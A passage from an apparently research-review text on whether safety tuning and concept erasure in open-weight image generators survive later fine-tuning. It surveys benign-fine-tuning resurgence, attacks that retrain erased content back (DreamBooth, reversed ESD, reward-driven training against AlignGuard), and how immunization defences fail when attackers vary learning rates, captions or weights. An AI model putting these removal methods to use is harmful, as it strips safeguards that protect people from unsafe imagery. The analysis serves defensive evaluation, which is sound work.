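That is a reason to worry about AlignGuard, whose safety tuning is a rank-4 LoRA. Merging the LoRA into the weights before release doesn't remove the worry, because the merged model computes exactly the same thing. However, the LoRA version of ESD also suppressed nudity more strongly before the later fine-tuning, so it had more suppression to lose. Kim and colleagues think this strength may explain the fast reversal. SDD, which removes nudity more aggressively than ESD, also lost more of its safety in most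 of their tests.

#### Signatures in FLUX.1

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev], a much newer open-weight model. Before fine-tuning, 3 per cent of its pictures contained an artist's signature, even though the prompts asked for one. After fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, none of which had signatures, the figure rose to 25 per cent. The model also produced more nudity in the paper's examples, but Kim and colleagues give no rate for it.

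The result shows that harmless training can bring back something a modern model had nearly stopped drawing. It is weaker evidence about safety tuning, because the developer had not published how it aligned FLUX.1. Safety tuning may have suppressed the signatures, but so may the model's distillation or a final round of training on clean pictures.

### Concept resurgence

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested more methods and more kinds of content. They use the term "concept resurgence" for when a model that has unlearned something regains it during later training on something else. They presented the study at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

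They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each model on random concepts from the same domain, such as other celebrities after 100 celebrities had been erased. For unsafe content, they erased hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, which Kim and colleagues' nudity tests don't cover, and used I2P prompts that the dataset rates at least 70 per cent likely to produce an inappropriate picture. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures in which an automatic classifier found the erased content, before and after fine-tuning.

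| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

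EraseDiff had removed the three objects almost completely, but after fine-tuning the model drew them in nearly every picture. Fine-tuning barely changed UCE's results on any task. SDD has no result for unsafe content because erasing that content left the model unable to draw anything.

UCE and SalUn look stable in the unsafe-content column partly because they had removed so little. After erasure, Q16 still marked 65 and 84 per cent of their images, respectively, as inappropriate. MACE is the only method in the table that started below 30 per cent and stayed near it. ESD and EraseDiff ended between 84 and 88 per cent. The comparison doesn't include the untuned model's rate, but those figures can't be far from it, since the prompts were chosen for being so likely to produce unsafe images.

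Training on other celebrities is also a demanding test of "unrelated" data, because faces share most of their features and relearning faces in general could easily restore a particular one. The erased concept returned less often when it was the comic-book character Iron Man. EraseDiff went from 0 to 37 per cent, ESD went from 0 to 10 per cent, and UCE stayed at 0.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erased objects turned up in pictures of other things. One model had forgotten cars, ships, birds and other objects, but still knew aeroplanes. After fine-tuning, a request for an aeroplane produced a car. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all had this fault on at least one of the object tasks, so UCE was not entirely stable despite its low numbers.

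#### Why unrelated training would undo erasure

To explain this, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model so that they could prove results about it. Erasure removes certain directions from the model, and fine-tuning partly restores them whenever its updates have any component along those directions.

A small component can also have a large effect. Suppose that fine-tuning starts with a slope $g$ along an erased direction, and that the loss curves upward there with curvature $h$. Training then moves the weights until the slope reaches zero, a distance of

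$$\frac{|g|}{h}$$

The weights move by 1 when the slope and curvature are both 1, but by 10 when the slope is only 0.01 and the curvature is 0.001. Drawing a Pokémon well hardly depends on how the model handles nudity, so harmless pictures like these will often produce low curvature along an erased direction and do little to hold the weights in place there.

This partly explains why the content of the new pictures matters less than one would expect, but not why the weights should drift toward the original model instead of away from it. Kim and colleagues' sneaker experiment suggests that they do drift toward it, at least for ESD. A plausible reason is that erasure made the model slightly worse at harmless pictures, which the original weights drew well, so the quickest way for fine-tuning to repair the damage is to undo the erasure.

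### SPQR and its robustness score

The largest comparison of erasure methods under harmless fine-tuning is the benchmark SPQR. Alam and colleagues applied eleven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned the resulting models in three ways: with a LoRA, by changing only the cross-attention layers, and by changing the whole denoiser. The training pictures came from three sources: about 5,000 everyday photographs with captions from the COCO dataset; everyday photographs with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi; and specialist images, either artistic drawings or medical scans.

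Alam and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning causes a general collapse of safety. They base this on a robustness score, printed as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\Delta_h)}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the model's harmfulness after fine-tuning minus its harmfulness before. Higher scores are better. If fine-tuning changes nothing, $\Delta_h$ is zero and $R$ is 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means perfect stability and anything above it means that the model became safer.

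Solving for the change gives

$$\Delta_h = \ln\frac{1-R}{R}$$

The meaning of $R$ depends on the units of harmfulness. The benchmark's safety score is 1 minus harmfulness divided by 100, which implies that harmfulness is a percentage. The published values of $R$ also rule out a share between 0 and 1, because a share could change by at most 1 in either direction. That would keep $R$ between 0.27 and 0.73, but the published values run from 0.011 to 1.000. The next table converts some of them to percentage-point changes in harmfulness after fine-tuning on the everyday photographs.

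| Method | Harmfulness before (%) | $R$, full | Implied change | $R$, LoRA | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2 | 0.980 | −3.9 | 0.980 | −3.9 |
| UCE | 7.4 | 0.942 | −2.8 | 0.819 | −1.5 |
| ESD | 6.4 | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.950 | −2.9 |
| SalUn | 0.2 | 0.726 | −1.0 | 1.000 | −7.6 or lower |
| STEREO | 0.8 | 0.383 | +0.5 | 0.923 | −2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | 0.159 | +1.7 | 0.087 | +2.4 |
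| Forget-Me-Not | 11.6 | 0.149 | +1.7 | 0.146 | +1.8 |

On this reading of the scores, safety did not collapse after fine-tuning. Seven of the eleven methods became safer after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, and the largest loss of safety among the others was 1.7 percentage points. The largest loss anywhere in the benchmark was about 4.5 points, for AdvUnlearn on Ring-A-Bell prompts.

Five of the eleven LoRA scores are also impossible, unless the safety scores and the robustness scores come from different prompts. For example, SalUn's harmfulness started at 0.2 per cent, so it can't have fallen by 7.6 points, and STEREO's can't have fallen by 2.5 points from 0.8 per cent. Alam and colleagues probably computed $R$ with a different scaling from the one they printed.

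A later experiment of theirs supports the same conclusion. They reapplied the original safety method to three fine-tuned models, which restored 86 per cent of the earlier safety for RECE, 81 per cent for ESD and 60 per cent for Forget-Me-Not. But according to the printed formula, fine-tuning had made RECE and ESD safer, so there should have been nothing to recover.

Alam and colleagues don't give unsafe rates after fine-tuning, so readers can't correct the scale. Their example pictures still show models becoming unsafe, and other studies have measured large losses of safety for some of the same methods. In Li and colleagues' tests of ResAlign, harmless fine-tuning on DiffusionDB removed about half of ESD's safety and about four-fifths of AdvUnlearn's, if the untuned model's original rate is used as $u$. Those tests are much stronger evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety than SPQR's scores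 are.

#### What the ranking can still tell us

SPQR's ranking of the methods may still be useful, since other studies partly confirm it. UCE scored near the top of SPQR and was the most stable method in Suriyakumar and colleagues' concept resurgence study. AdvUnlearn scored near the bottom of SPQR and lost the most on one of Li and colleagues' two harmless datasets. MACE did reasonably well in both SPQR and the concept resurgence study. But EraseDiff tied for third in SPQR under full fine-tuning and lost nearly everything in the concept resurgence study. The middle of the ranking seems to depend heavily on the data and the concept.

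EraseDiff may have looked safe before fine-tuning partly because it could hardly draw anything. Its safety score was 0.988, but its image quality was by far the worst of the eleven methods. Full fine-tuning on harmless data improved its FID by 217 points, and in restoring its ability to draw may also have restored its ability to draw unsafe pictures. All eleven methods improved in FID, and none got a worse CLIP score, so a developer who monitors only image quality would see no warning sign.

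The type of harmless data also mattered. Every method scored lower after training on captions in other languages than after training on specialist pictures. ESD, for example, averaged 0.291 on the four languages and 0.652 on the drawings and scans. Medical scans did especially little damage to most methods. Alam and colleagues suggest that a change of language may shift how text connects to images. If so, adapting a model for the Arabic or Hindi market would put the model's safety at greater risk than training it on a hospital's X-rays.

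### Whether LoRA is gentler than full fine-tuning

In SPQR's tests, LoRA training damaged some safety methods less than full fine-tuning did, possibly because LoRA changes the model in only a few directions and leaves most of the safety tuning alone. STEREO scored 0.923 after LoRA training and 0.383 after full fine-tuning, and ESD, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands also scored much higher with LoRA. MACE and Forget-Me-Not scored about the same after either kind of training, and RECE scored 0.980 after both. LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning to SPM, UCE and AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn, for example, scored 0.087 after LoRA training and 0.159 after full fine-tuning.

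These comparisons rely only on the order of the scores, so the faulty scale matters less, although STEREO's 0.923 is one of the impossible values. Alam and colleagues also varied the LoRA's size for four methods on three versions of Stable Diffusion. In all twelve cases, the score fell as the LoRA got bigger. For UCE on version 1.5, it fell from 0.923 with the smallest LoRA to 0.671 with the largest.

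So a small LoRA weakens safety less than a large one, but using LoRA doesn't guarantee that safety survives. Kim and colleagues' table shows the same unevenness in raw rates, with SDD losing more safety to a LoRA than to full fine-tuning on all three datasets. Since most people who adapt image models use LoRA, it would be a mistake to assume full fine-tuning is the worst case and test a safety method only against that.

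### Resisting prompts and resisting training

In Ahn and Jung's tests, adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk got past UCE far more often than they got past AdvUnlearn. But after harmless fine-tuning, UCE kept what safety it had, while AdvUnlearn lost most of its own.

The methods' designs may explain this result. UCE solves an equation once and edits the cross-attention layers to match, which leaves attackers other ways to reach the content. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder to map unsafe prompts to embeddings that one fixed denoiser turns into safe images. Once a user retrains the denoiser, those embeddings may no longer produce safe images. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested. But given the figures, success against adversarial prompts can't be used as a stand-in for durability under fine-tuning, at least for erasure methods.

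### Training meant to bring the content back

Someone can bring back erased harmful content by training the model on it. This works on every erasure method researchers have tried it on, but how much training it takes is still an open question.

The shortest attack in the literature on malicious fine-tuning, from Pan and colleagues' study, used about 20 updates. The undefended Stable Diffusion 2.1 then produced some harmful pictures, but nobody had erased a concept from that model, so the result doesn't show that 20 updates largely restore erased content. In GIFT's tests, the ESD model needed about 100 updates to recover Van Gogh's style. Even 100 updates take little time on a single graphics card, so the difference doesn't matter for security in practice. The speed fits Gao and colleagues' point that erasure leaves related concepts, such as skin, intact.

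In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) deliberately try to reverse erasure to test whether UCE and ESD remove a concept or only suppress it. They argue that if light fine-tuning restores the concept, the model must have kept it. Both of their attacks require access to the weights. One uses DreamBooth to teach the erased model the concept from a few reference pictures. The other runs ESD in reverse, training the model to move its predictions toward the concept instead of away from it. Erased concepts often came back in good visual quality after little training.

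The practical conclusion is sound, since anyone with the weights can do the same. The conclusion about dormant content is harder to accept. DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they have never seen, and Creţu and colleagues' experiment with Sprigatito showed how well fine-tuning can do that. We should therefore expect DreamBooth to succeed whether the concept was dormant or gone. Telling the two apart would require comparing how fast an erased model relearns a concept with how fast a similar model learns it for the first time.

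The reversed version of ESD has a different weakness. In Liu and Zhang's formula, the erased model, with weights $\theta'$, has to match the predictions of a model with weights $\theta$. If $\theta$ stands for the original model, the attack copies the concept from that model into the erased one. It would then show only that a model can learn from its own unerased version, which is not in dispute.

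Liu and Zhang also state the problem formally. An erasure method makes the probability of a forbidden picture zero for a limited set of prompts, and if a small change to the weights and the prompt makes that probability positive, the concept "is not genuinely removed". This definition is very strict. A diffusion model starts from random noise that can take any value, so hardly any picture has a probability of exactly zero, and by this standard perhaps no concept has ever been removed from a model. Safety depends on how large the probability becomes and how much work it takes to raise it that far.

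They do identify a conflict that no definition will remove, which they call a potential paradox between personalization and erasure. Users want models that can learn a new face, style or object from a few pictures, but the same ability lets users teach a model what its developer took out.

### The one test on a preference-tuned model

Every result so far concerns concept erasure or models whose safety tuning is unknown. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, reports the only direct test of a preference-tuned generator. Its attack on the AlignGuard version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 raised the share of sexual prompts that produced a harmful picture from 56 per cent to nearly 90.

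The attacker has the weights but needs no harmful pictures. The model generates several pictures for each prompt, an automatic classifier rates how harmful they are, and training makes the more harmful ones more likely. Because the model learns only from its own output, the attack makes it do more often what it already does sometimes, and can't add a new concept as DreamBooth can. That is fairly strong evidence that the model could still generate sexual content after AlignGuard.

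The rise to nearly 90 per cent came from training on 200 sexual prompts. Russinovich and colleagues describe the effects of training on ten prompts only as "qualitatively similar". Microsoft (2026) mentions only the ten-prompt run in its blog post about the work and gives no rate, so a reader of both could mistakenly attribute the rise to nearly 90 per cent to ten prompts. An older reinforcement learning method, tried on the same ten prompts, raised harmfulness only modestly. If Russinovich and colleagues had used that method alone, AlignGuard would have looked much more durable than it is.

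Before the attack, the safety-tuned model already produced harmful pictures for 56 per cent of the prompts in the Microsoft test. AlignGuard had brought version 2.1 down to 12 per cent on Liu and colleagues' own test prompts, but the Microsoft test used other prompts and another classifier. It also has no figure for the untuned model, so we can't tell how much of AlignGuard's safety the attack removed. If plain Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have produced harmful pictures for 90 per cent of these prompts, the attack removed all the safety that AlignGuard had added. If the true figure is 60 per cent, AlignGuard had added very little, and the attack made the model less safe than the untuned version. The final rate may also be inflated, because the classifier that supplied the reward also did the final scoring, and training can find pictures that this classifier rates as more harmful than they are.

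Ordinary picture quality hardly changed. After training on sexual prompts alone, violent and disturbing pictures increased less, and less consistently, than sexual ones. In the same paper, training on one mild prompt made language models comply with many unrelated kinds of harmful request. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that language models have something like a single switch for refusing, while safety tuning in an image model may be partly self-censorship and partly real suppression of particular concepts. The way AlignGuard was built may also explain the weaker effect on other harms. Its developers trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories and merged them, so an attack could reverse much of the safety training on sexual content without affecting the other categories.

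Russinovich and colleagues chose AlignGuard because they knew of no other public diffusion model of its kind, which partly explains why the evidence is so thin. They tested one checkpoint against one family of attacks, all with harmful intent. None of the studies of harmless fine-tuning included a preference-tuned model, so nobody has reported how fine-tuning on a few hundred Pokémon pictures would affect AlignGuard or DUO.

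## Whether defences against fine-tuning hold when the attacker differs from the one simulated

To immunize a model against fine-tuning, a developer has to choose which attacks to simulate. IMMA simulates someone fine-tuning the model on forbidden images, and ResAlign simulates many users with different images and methods. Once the weights are public, people can fine-tune the model in ways the developer did not simulate.

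Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection remains when the attacker differs from the one simulated, in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. Their team, at Virginia Tech, is separate from Li, Gu and colleagues, who developed ResAlign. The Virginia Tech team concluded that immunization overfits to the simulated attacker, working much better against the attack used in its training than against small variations on it.

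### Changing one thing about the attacker

Researchers took models immunized with published methods, kept the weights fixed, and ran the attack that each method's developers had used. They then repeated the attack, changing only the data, the training configuration or the starting weights.

Changing the data means using different pictures of the same forbidden style, captioning them differently, or altering them slightly. Some alterations were random, and others used the immunized model's own gradients. Changing the training configuration means, for example, using a different learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update.

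Third, an attacker can rewrite the released weights so that the model draws exactly the same pictures but responds differently to training. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights. Weights of 2 and 3 give an output of 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6. But if training adds 1 to the first weight, the output becomes 9 in the first case and 12 in the second. A defence that shaped how the original weights respond to training may not work on the rewritten ones.

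### The similarity gap ratio

To measure protection, Li, Wang and colleagues used the similarity gap ratio, which Zheng and Yeh had introduced with IMMA:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{U_0 - U_{\mathrm{imm}}}{U_0}$$

Here $U_0$ is how closely the pictures resemble the forbidden style after someone has fine-tuned a model that was not immunized, and $U_{\mathrm{imm}}$ is the same measure for the immunized model. If the similarity is 0.80 without immunization and 0.64 with it, the ratio is 20. A ratio of zero means immunization gave no protection, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the style better than the other one.

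The published ratios average three measures of similarity, which can differ widely. For the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, IMMA's ratio was 12.5 with CLIP, 40.8 with DINO (another image-recognition model) and 17.4 with LPIPS, for an average of 23.57. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so no defence could get close to 100.

The ratio can also fall because the model without immunization learned less, which wouldn't help an attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues checked for this. When they changed the learning rate, $U_0$ moved by at most 0.024 for any artist, while $U_{\mathrm{imm}}$ rose by between 0.038 and 0.209. In the example above, if $U_0$ fell to 0.79 and $U_{\mathrm{imm}}$ rose to 0.76, the ratio would drop from 20 to about 4, and nearly all of that drop would reflect a real gain for the attacker.

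### How much protection IMMA and CLAMP lost

*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAMP, a newer defence designed to withstand thousands of harmful updates. It trains the model so that each harmful update is smaller than the last. If the first update moves the weights by 1 and each later one moves them 0.9 times as far as the one before, the total movement cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, no matter how long the attacker continues. This limit applies only while the weights stay near their released values, because the updates shrink this way only there.

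The table gives the similarity gap ratio for five artists' styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The "combined data" attack uses new pictures, new captions and model-specific alterations together. The last two columns show the more damaging of two settings.

| Defence | Artist | Expected attack | Combined data | Learning rate | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Van Gogh | 17.63 | 6.46 | 5.09 | 7.36 |
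| IMMA | Tyler Edlin | 18.62 | 12.91 | 4.02 | 7.65 |
| IMMA | Kilian Eng | 21.80 | 6.80 | 3.89 | 7.87 |
| IMMA | Thomas Kinkade | 18.43 | 6.23 | 0.75 | 4.81 |
| IMMA | Kelly McKernan | 23.57 | −1.53 | 3.54 | 12.91 |
| CLAMP | Van Gogh | 18.41 | 7.07 | 5.44 | 5.26 |
| CLAMP | Tyler Edlin | 40.08 | 17.93 | 6.70 | 16.85 |
| CLAMP | Kilian Eng | 21.47 | 6.40 | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| CLAMP | Thomas Kinkade | 30.52 | 14.23 | 8.76 | 7.01 |
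| CLAMP | Kelly McKernan | 37.18 | 31.92 | 23.76 | 16.91 |

Every change weakened both defences for every artist. On average, changing the learning rate weakened them most, lowering IMMA's ratio from 20.0 to 3.5 and CLAMP's from 29.5 to 9.2. It is also the easiest change to make, since it requires no new pictures and someone might make it without knowing that the model was immunized.

The losses are uneven. The combined data changes removed all of IMMA's protection for McKernan's style, but CLAMP kept 31.92 of its 37.18 points. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret IMMA's −1.53 as a sign that the immunized model had become more vulnerable than the unimmunized one. But the standard deviation across runs was 1.57, so it is safer to conclude only that no protection was left. Chris Thomas co-wrote both this study and the CLAMP paper, so a careless reimplementation is less likely to explain CLAMP's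 losses.

New captions alone cut IMMA's average ratio to 9.1, while new pictures alone cut it only to 13.3. Captions may have mattered more because much of the protection was tied to the protected artist's name. In the cross-attention layers, immunization had amplified the model's response to that name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names. Park and colleagues see a similar weakness in erasing concepts by their words. CLAMP depended less on wording, averaging 23.6 after new captions and 21.3 after new pictures.

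CLAMP's protection also weakened on three language models. After the expected attack, at most 4.8 per cent of the immunized models' answers to harmful requests were harmful. When the attacker optimized the training data against the immunized model, 60 to 82 per cent were. Part of that rise came from the attack being stronger, because it made undefended models more harmful too. But CLAMP's advantage over undefended models also largely disappeared.

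#### When the developer's own pictures are unrepresentative

The simulation can be wrong even when the attacker does nothing unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested CondNum, a defence for image classifiers, after training it on synthetic pictures of the forbidden classes, while the attacker used real photographs, as before. Compared with training on real photographs, the ratio fell from 21.0 to 6.7 on one set of car pictures, from 35.6 to 6.5 on another, and from 5.6 to −5.0 on flowers.

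This could be a serious problem for the worst kinds of imagery. A developer who wants to immunize a generator against child abuse images can't lawfully build an ordinary training set of them, and would have to use a stand-in. The result comes from classifying cars, which is very different from generating pictures, so it is only a warning.

### Several concepts at once

IMMA protects against one concept at a time. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, extended it to several with a method called MIMA. For each forbidden concept, MIMA simulates one training update, which gives a slightly different model per concept. It then merges these models into one and changes the released weights so that the merged model has a high error on all the concepts:

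$$\max_\theta \sum_n L\big(x_n, c_n;\ \mathrm{Merge}(\theta'_1, \ldots, \theta'_N)\big)$$

$\theta'_n$ are the weights after simulated training on concept $n$, and $x_n$ and $c_n$ are that concept's pictures and text. In part of the cross-attention layers, the merging step solves an equation that makes the merged model respond to each concept as the model trained on that concept would. It averages the remaining weights.

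In Zheng and Yeh's own tests of MIMA on groups of three concepts, the ratio was between 19.5 and 50.4 with DINO and between 6.9 and 14.8 with CLIP. They also say that MIMA can be applied without knowing which fine-tuning method an attacker will use.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested MIMA on four groups of two or three artists. The mean ratio was 20.77 under the expected attack, 8.20 with new captions and −5.30 with a changed learning rate. This negative result is more convincing than IMMA's, because all four groups fell below zero and the immunized model learned every artist slightly better than the model without immunization. It is unclear why MIMA would help the attacker. MIMA doesn't require the attacker's method to be named in advance, but it evidently wasn't robust to changes in how that method was used.

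### Defenders who expect the change

A developer could respond by simulating more kinds of attack. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this for captions, using IMMA to immunize models on five different prompts per artist instead of one. The average ratio was no better when the attacker used new captions (8.8, compared with 9.1 for ordinary IMMA), and it stayed about the same against the expected attack (18.8).

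This was a fairly weak attempt to anticipate the attacker. All five prompts contained the artist's name and varied only the other wording, which mattered less. The attacker's captions described the style without the name. A defender who also trained on descriptions without names might do better.

The learning-rate experiment is harder to explain away, because the defender simulated the exact learning rate that the attacker later used. IMMA's average ratio was 6.0 with this preparation and 6.8 without it. CLAMP did worse with it, at 14.7 compared with 20.6.

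This result counts against both defences, but it also suggests that overfitting to one learning rate isn't the only problem. If it were, simulating the right learning rate should have restored the protection. Some attacks may be too strong for these defences even when the developer anticipates them. Alternatively, the defences' other settings may have needed adjusting to suit the new learning rate.

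Simulating attacks more accurately may still help. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), developers train image generators not to reproduce protected pictures, and attackers retrain the models to undo this. Longer simulated attacks were better than short ones at predicting the direction in which a later attack moved the weights. IMMA and MIMA simulate a single update at a time, so they may defend against weight changes in the wrong direction.

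### Artists' styles and unsafe pictures

The image-generation tests cover only artists' styles, not nudity or violence, and use only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and small LoRAs trained on 20 pictures. The finding about captions may not carry over to nudity, because an artist's style usually has a name attached, whereas people can ask for nudity in many ways. The ratio measures resemblance to a set of reference pictures, and a picture can be unsafe without resembling any of them.

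A little evidence suggests that IMMA still gives some protection against unsafe content when the later user differs from the simulated one. In the comparison by Li, Gu and colleagues, IP after fine-tuning on the harmless DreamBench++ pictures was 0.075 for IMMA and 0.166 for ESD, though a harmless user is much easier to defend against than an attacker.

Li, Wang and colleagues' results show that four published defences are fragile, and give good reason to distrust any defence that its developers tested only against the attack they had simulated. The team did not test ResAlign or GIFT, so the results don't establish how much protection those two would lose.

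### Longer training on language models

An attacker can also differ from the simulated one by training for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences for language models and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example by simulating only a short attack or allowing only a bounded change to the weights. Once the developer has released the model with its defence, nothing enforces those limits, and the attacker can choose how long to train.

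Six of the defences were applied to four open-weight models. Each defended model was then trained on harmful answers for three passes through the data, once at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release, with an average rise of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

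"More harmful than at release" includes increases as small as 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the model Zephyr-7B. But the defended model started with much lower scores on ordinary tasks than the undefended one (0.425 compared with 0.664), so it may have been harder to train for any purpose, harmful or not. Each run used a single random seed, and Zloczower and colleagues point out that even VAA might fail under a longer attack.

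Language-model defences are only roughly comparable to those for image generators, but some of the designs match. Several simulate an attack, as IMMA and ResAlign do, and one, RepNoise, pushes internal activations for harmful text toward noise, much as GIFT does for images. Zloczower and colleagues did not test RepNoise or any other defence of that type, so neither they nor Li, Wang and colleagues tested GIFT's approach.

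Newer work has started to assume that attackers have more freedom. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which mainly concerns language models, argues that a realistic attacker controls the training settings and has a certain training budget. Its method, BECON, tries to put the model on a plateau where harmful training makes little progress. Zloczower and colleagues describe how continued training could still defeat such a defence by eventually carrying the model across the plateau to a slope.

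### ResAlign's own tests

ResAlign was designed to prevent overfitting. Some of the users it simulates train on unsafe images.

One of their experiments shows both the problem and a partial remedy. They trained three versions of ResAlign, each simulating a different set of fine-tuning methods, then fine-tuned each version in four ways. The table gives IP after fine-tuning (LyCORIS is a relative of LoRA).

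| Simulated methods | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LyCORIS | SVDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning only | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| LoRA only | 0.096 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

After full fine-tuning, the version that had simulated only LoRA produced more than three times as much unsafe output as the version that had simulated full fine-tuning. Simulating both methods removed most of this weakness. In a later experiment, simulating a wider range of methods lowered IP from 0.069 to 0.048 after training with DoRA, a variant of LoRA.

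ResAlign also held up against changes in learning rate, which did the most damage to IMMA and CLAMP. Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned it with seven learning-rate settings, some outside the range they had simulated. IP stayed at or below 0.018 after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and at or below 0.069 after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

But those runs used harmless pictures, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues changed the learning rate for an attacker training on the forbidden style. When ResAlign's developers used explicit pictures, they varied the proportion of those pictures, their order and the training objective. They did not report combining explicit pictures with a new learning rate or rewritten starting weights. Judging by the other defences, that combination is the most likely to defeat ResAlign.

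An attacker might use adversarial prompts instead of fine-tuning. Prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ResAlign 33.9 per cent of the time, compared with 24.6 per cent against AdvUnlearn and 83.1 per cent against ESD. Using AdvUnlearn's text encoder with ResAlign lowered the rate to 8.5 per cent, but this mainly helps hosted models, whose users can't replace the encoder.

### What an independent test of ResAlign would need

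*Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) includes ResAlign in an independent comparison of erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It measures how well the models combine the right objects, colours and positions in an image, and how often they produce nudity. For the safety-first version of ResAlign, one composition score fell by 13 per cent and another rose by 6. These results help in judging side effects, but the comparison did not test whether the erasure survives later fine-tuning.

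Li, Gu and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so another team could run new attacks from the same weights. The team would need explicit and harmless pictures not used in ResAlign's training. It would vary the data, the training configuration and the starting weights separately, then together. It would run each attack well beyond the 200 updates of ResAlign's main tests, using several random seeds and taking measurements along the way.

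The testers would run every attack on the untuned model and on a model treated with ESD alone, to see what ResAlign adds to ordinary erasure. They would report unsafe rates alongside any ratio, because an attacker cares only about how well the immunized model works after the attack, and the attack with the lowest similarity gap ratio doesn't necessarily produce the most unsafe pictures. They would also measure picture quality after each attack, since a model that produces only distorted bodies is of little use to the attacker.
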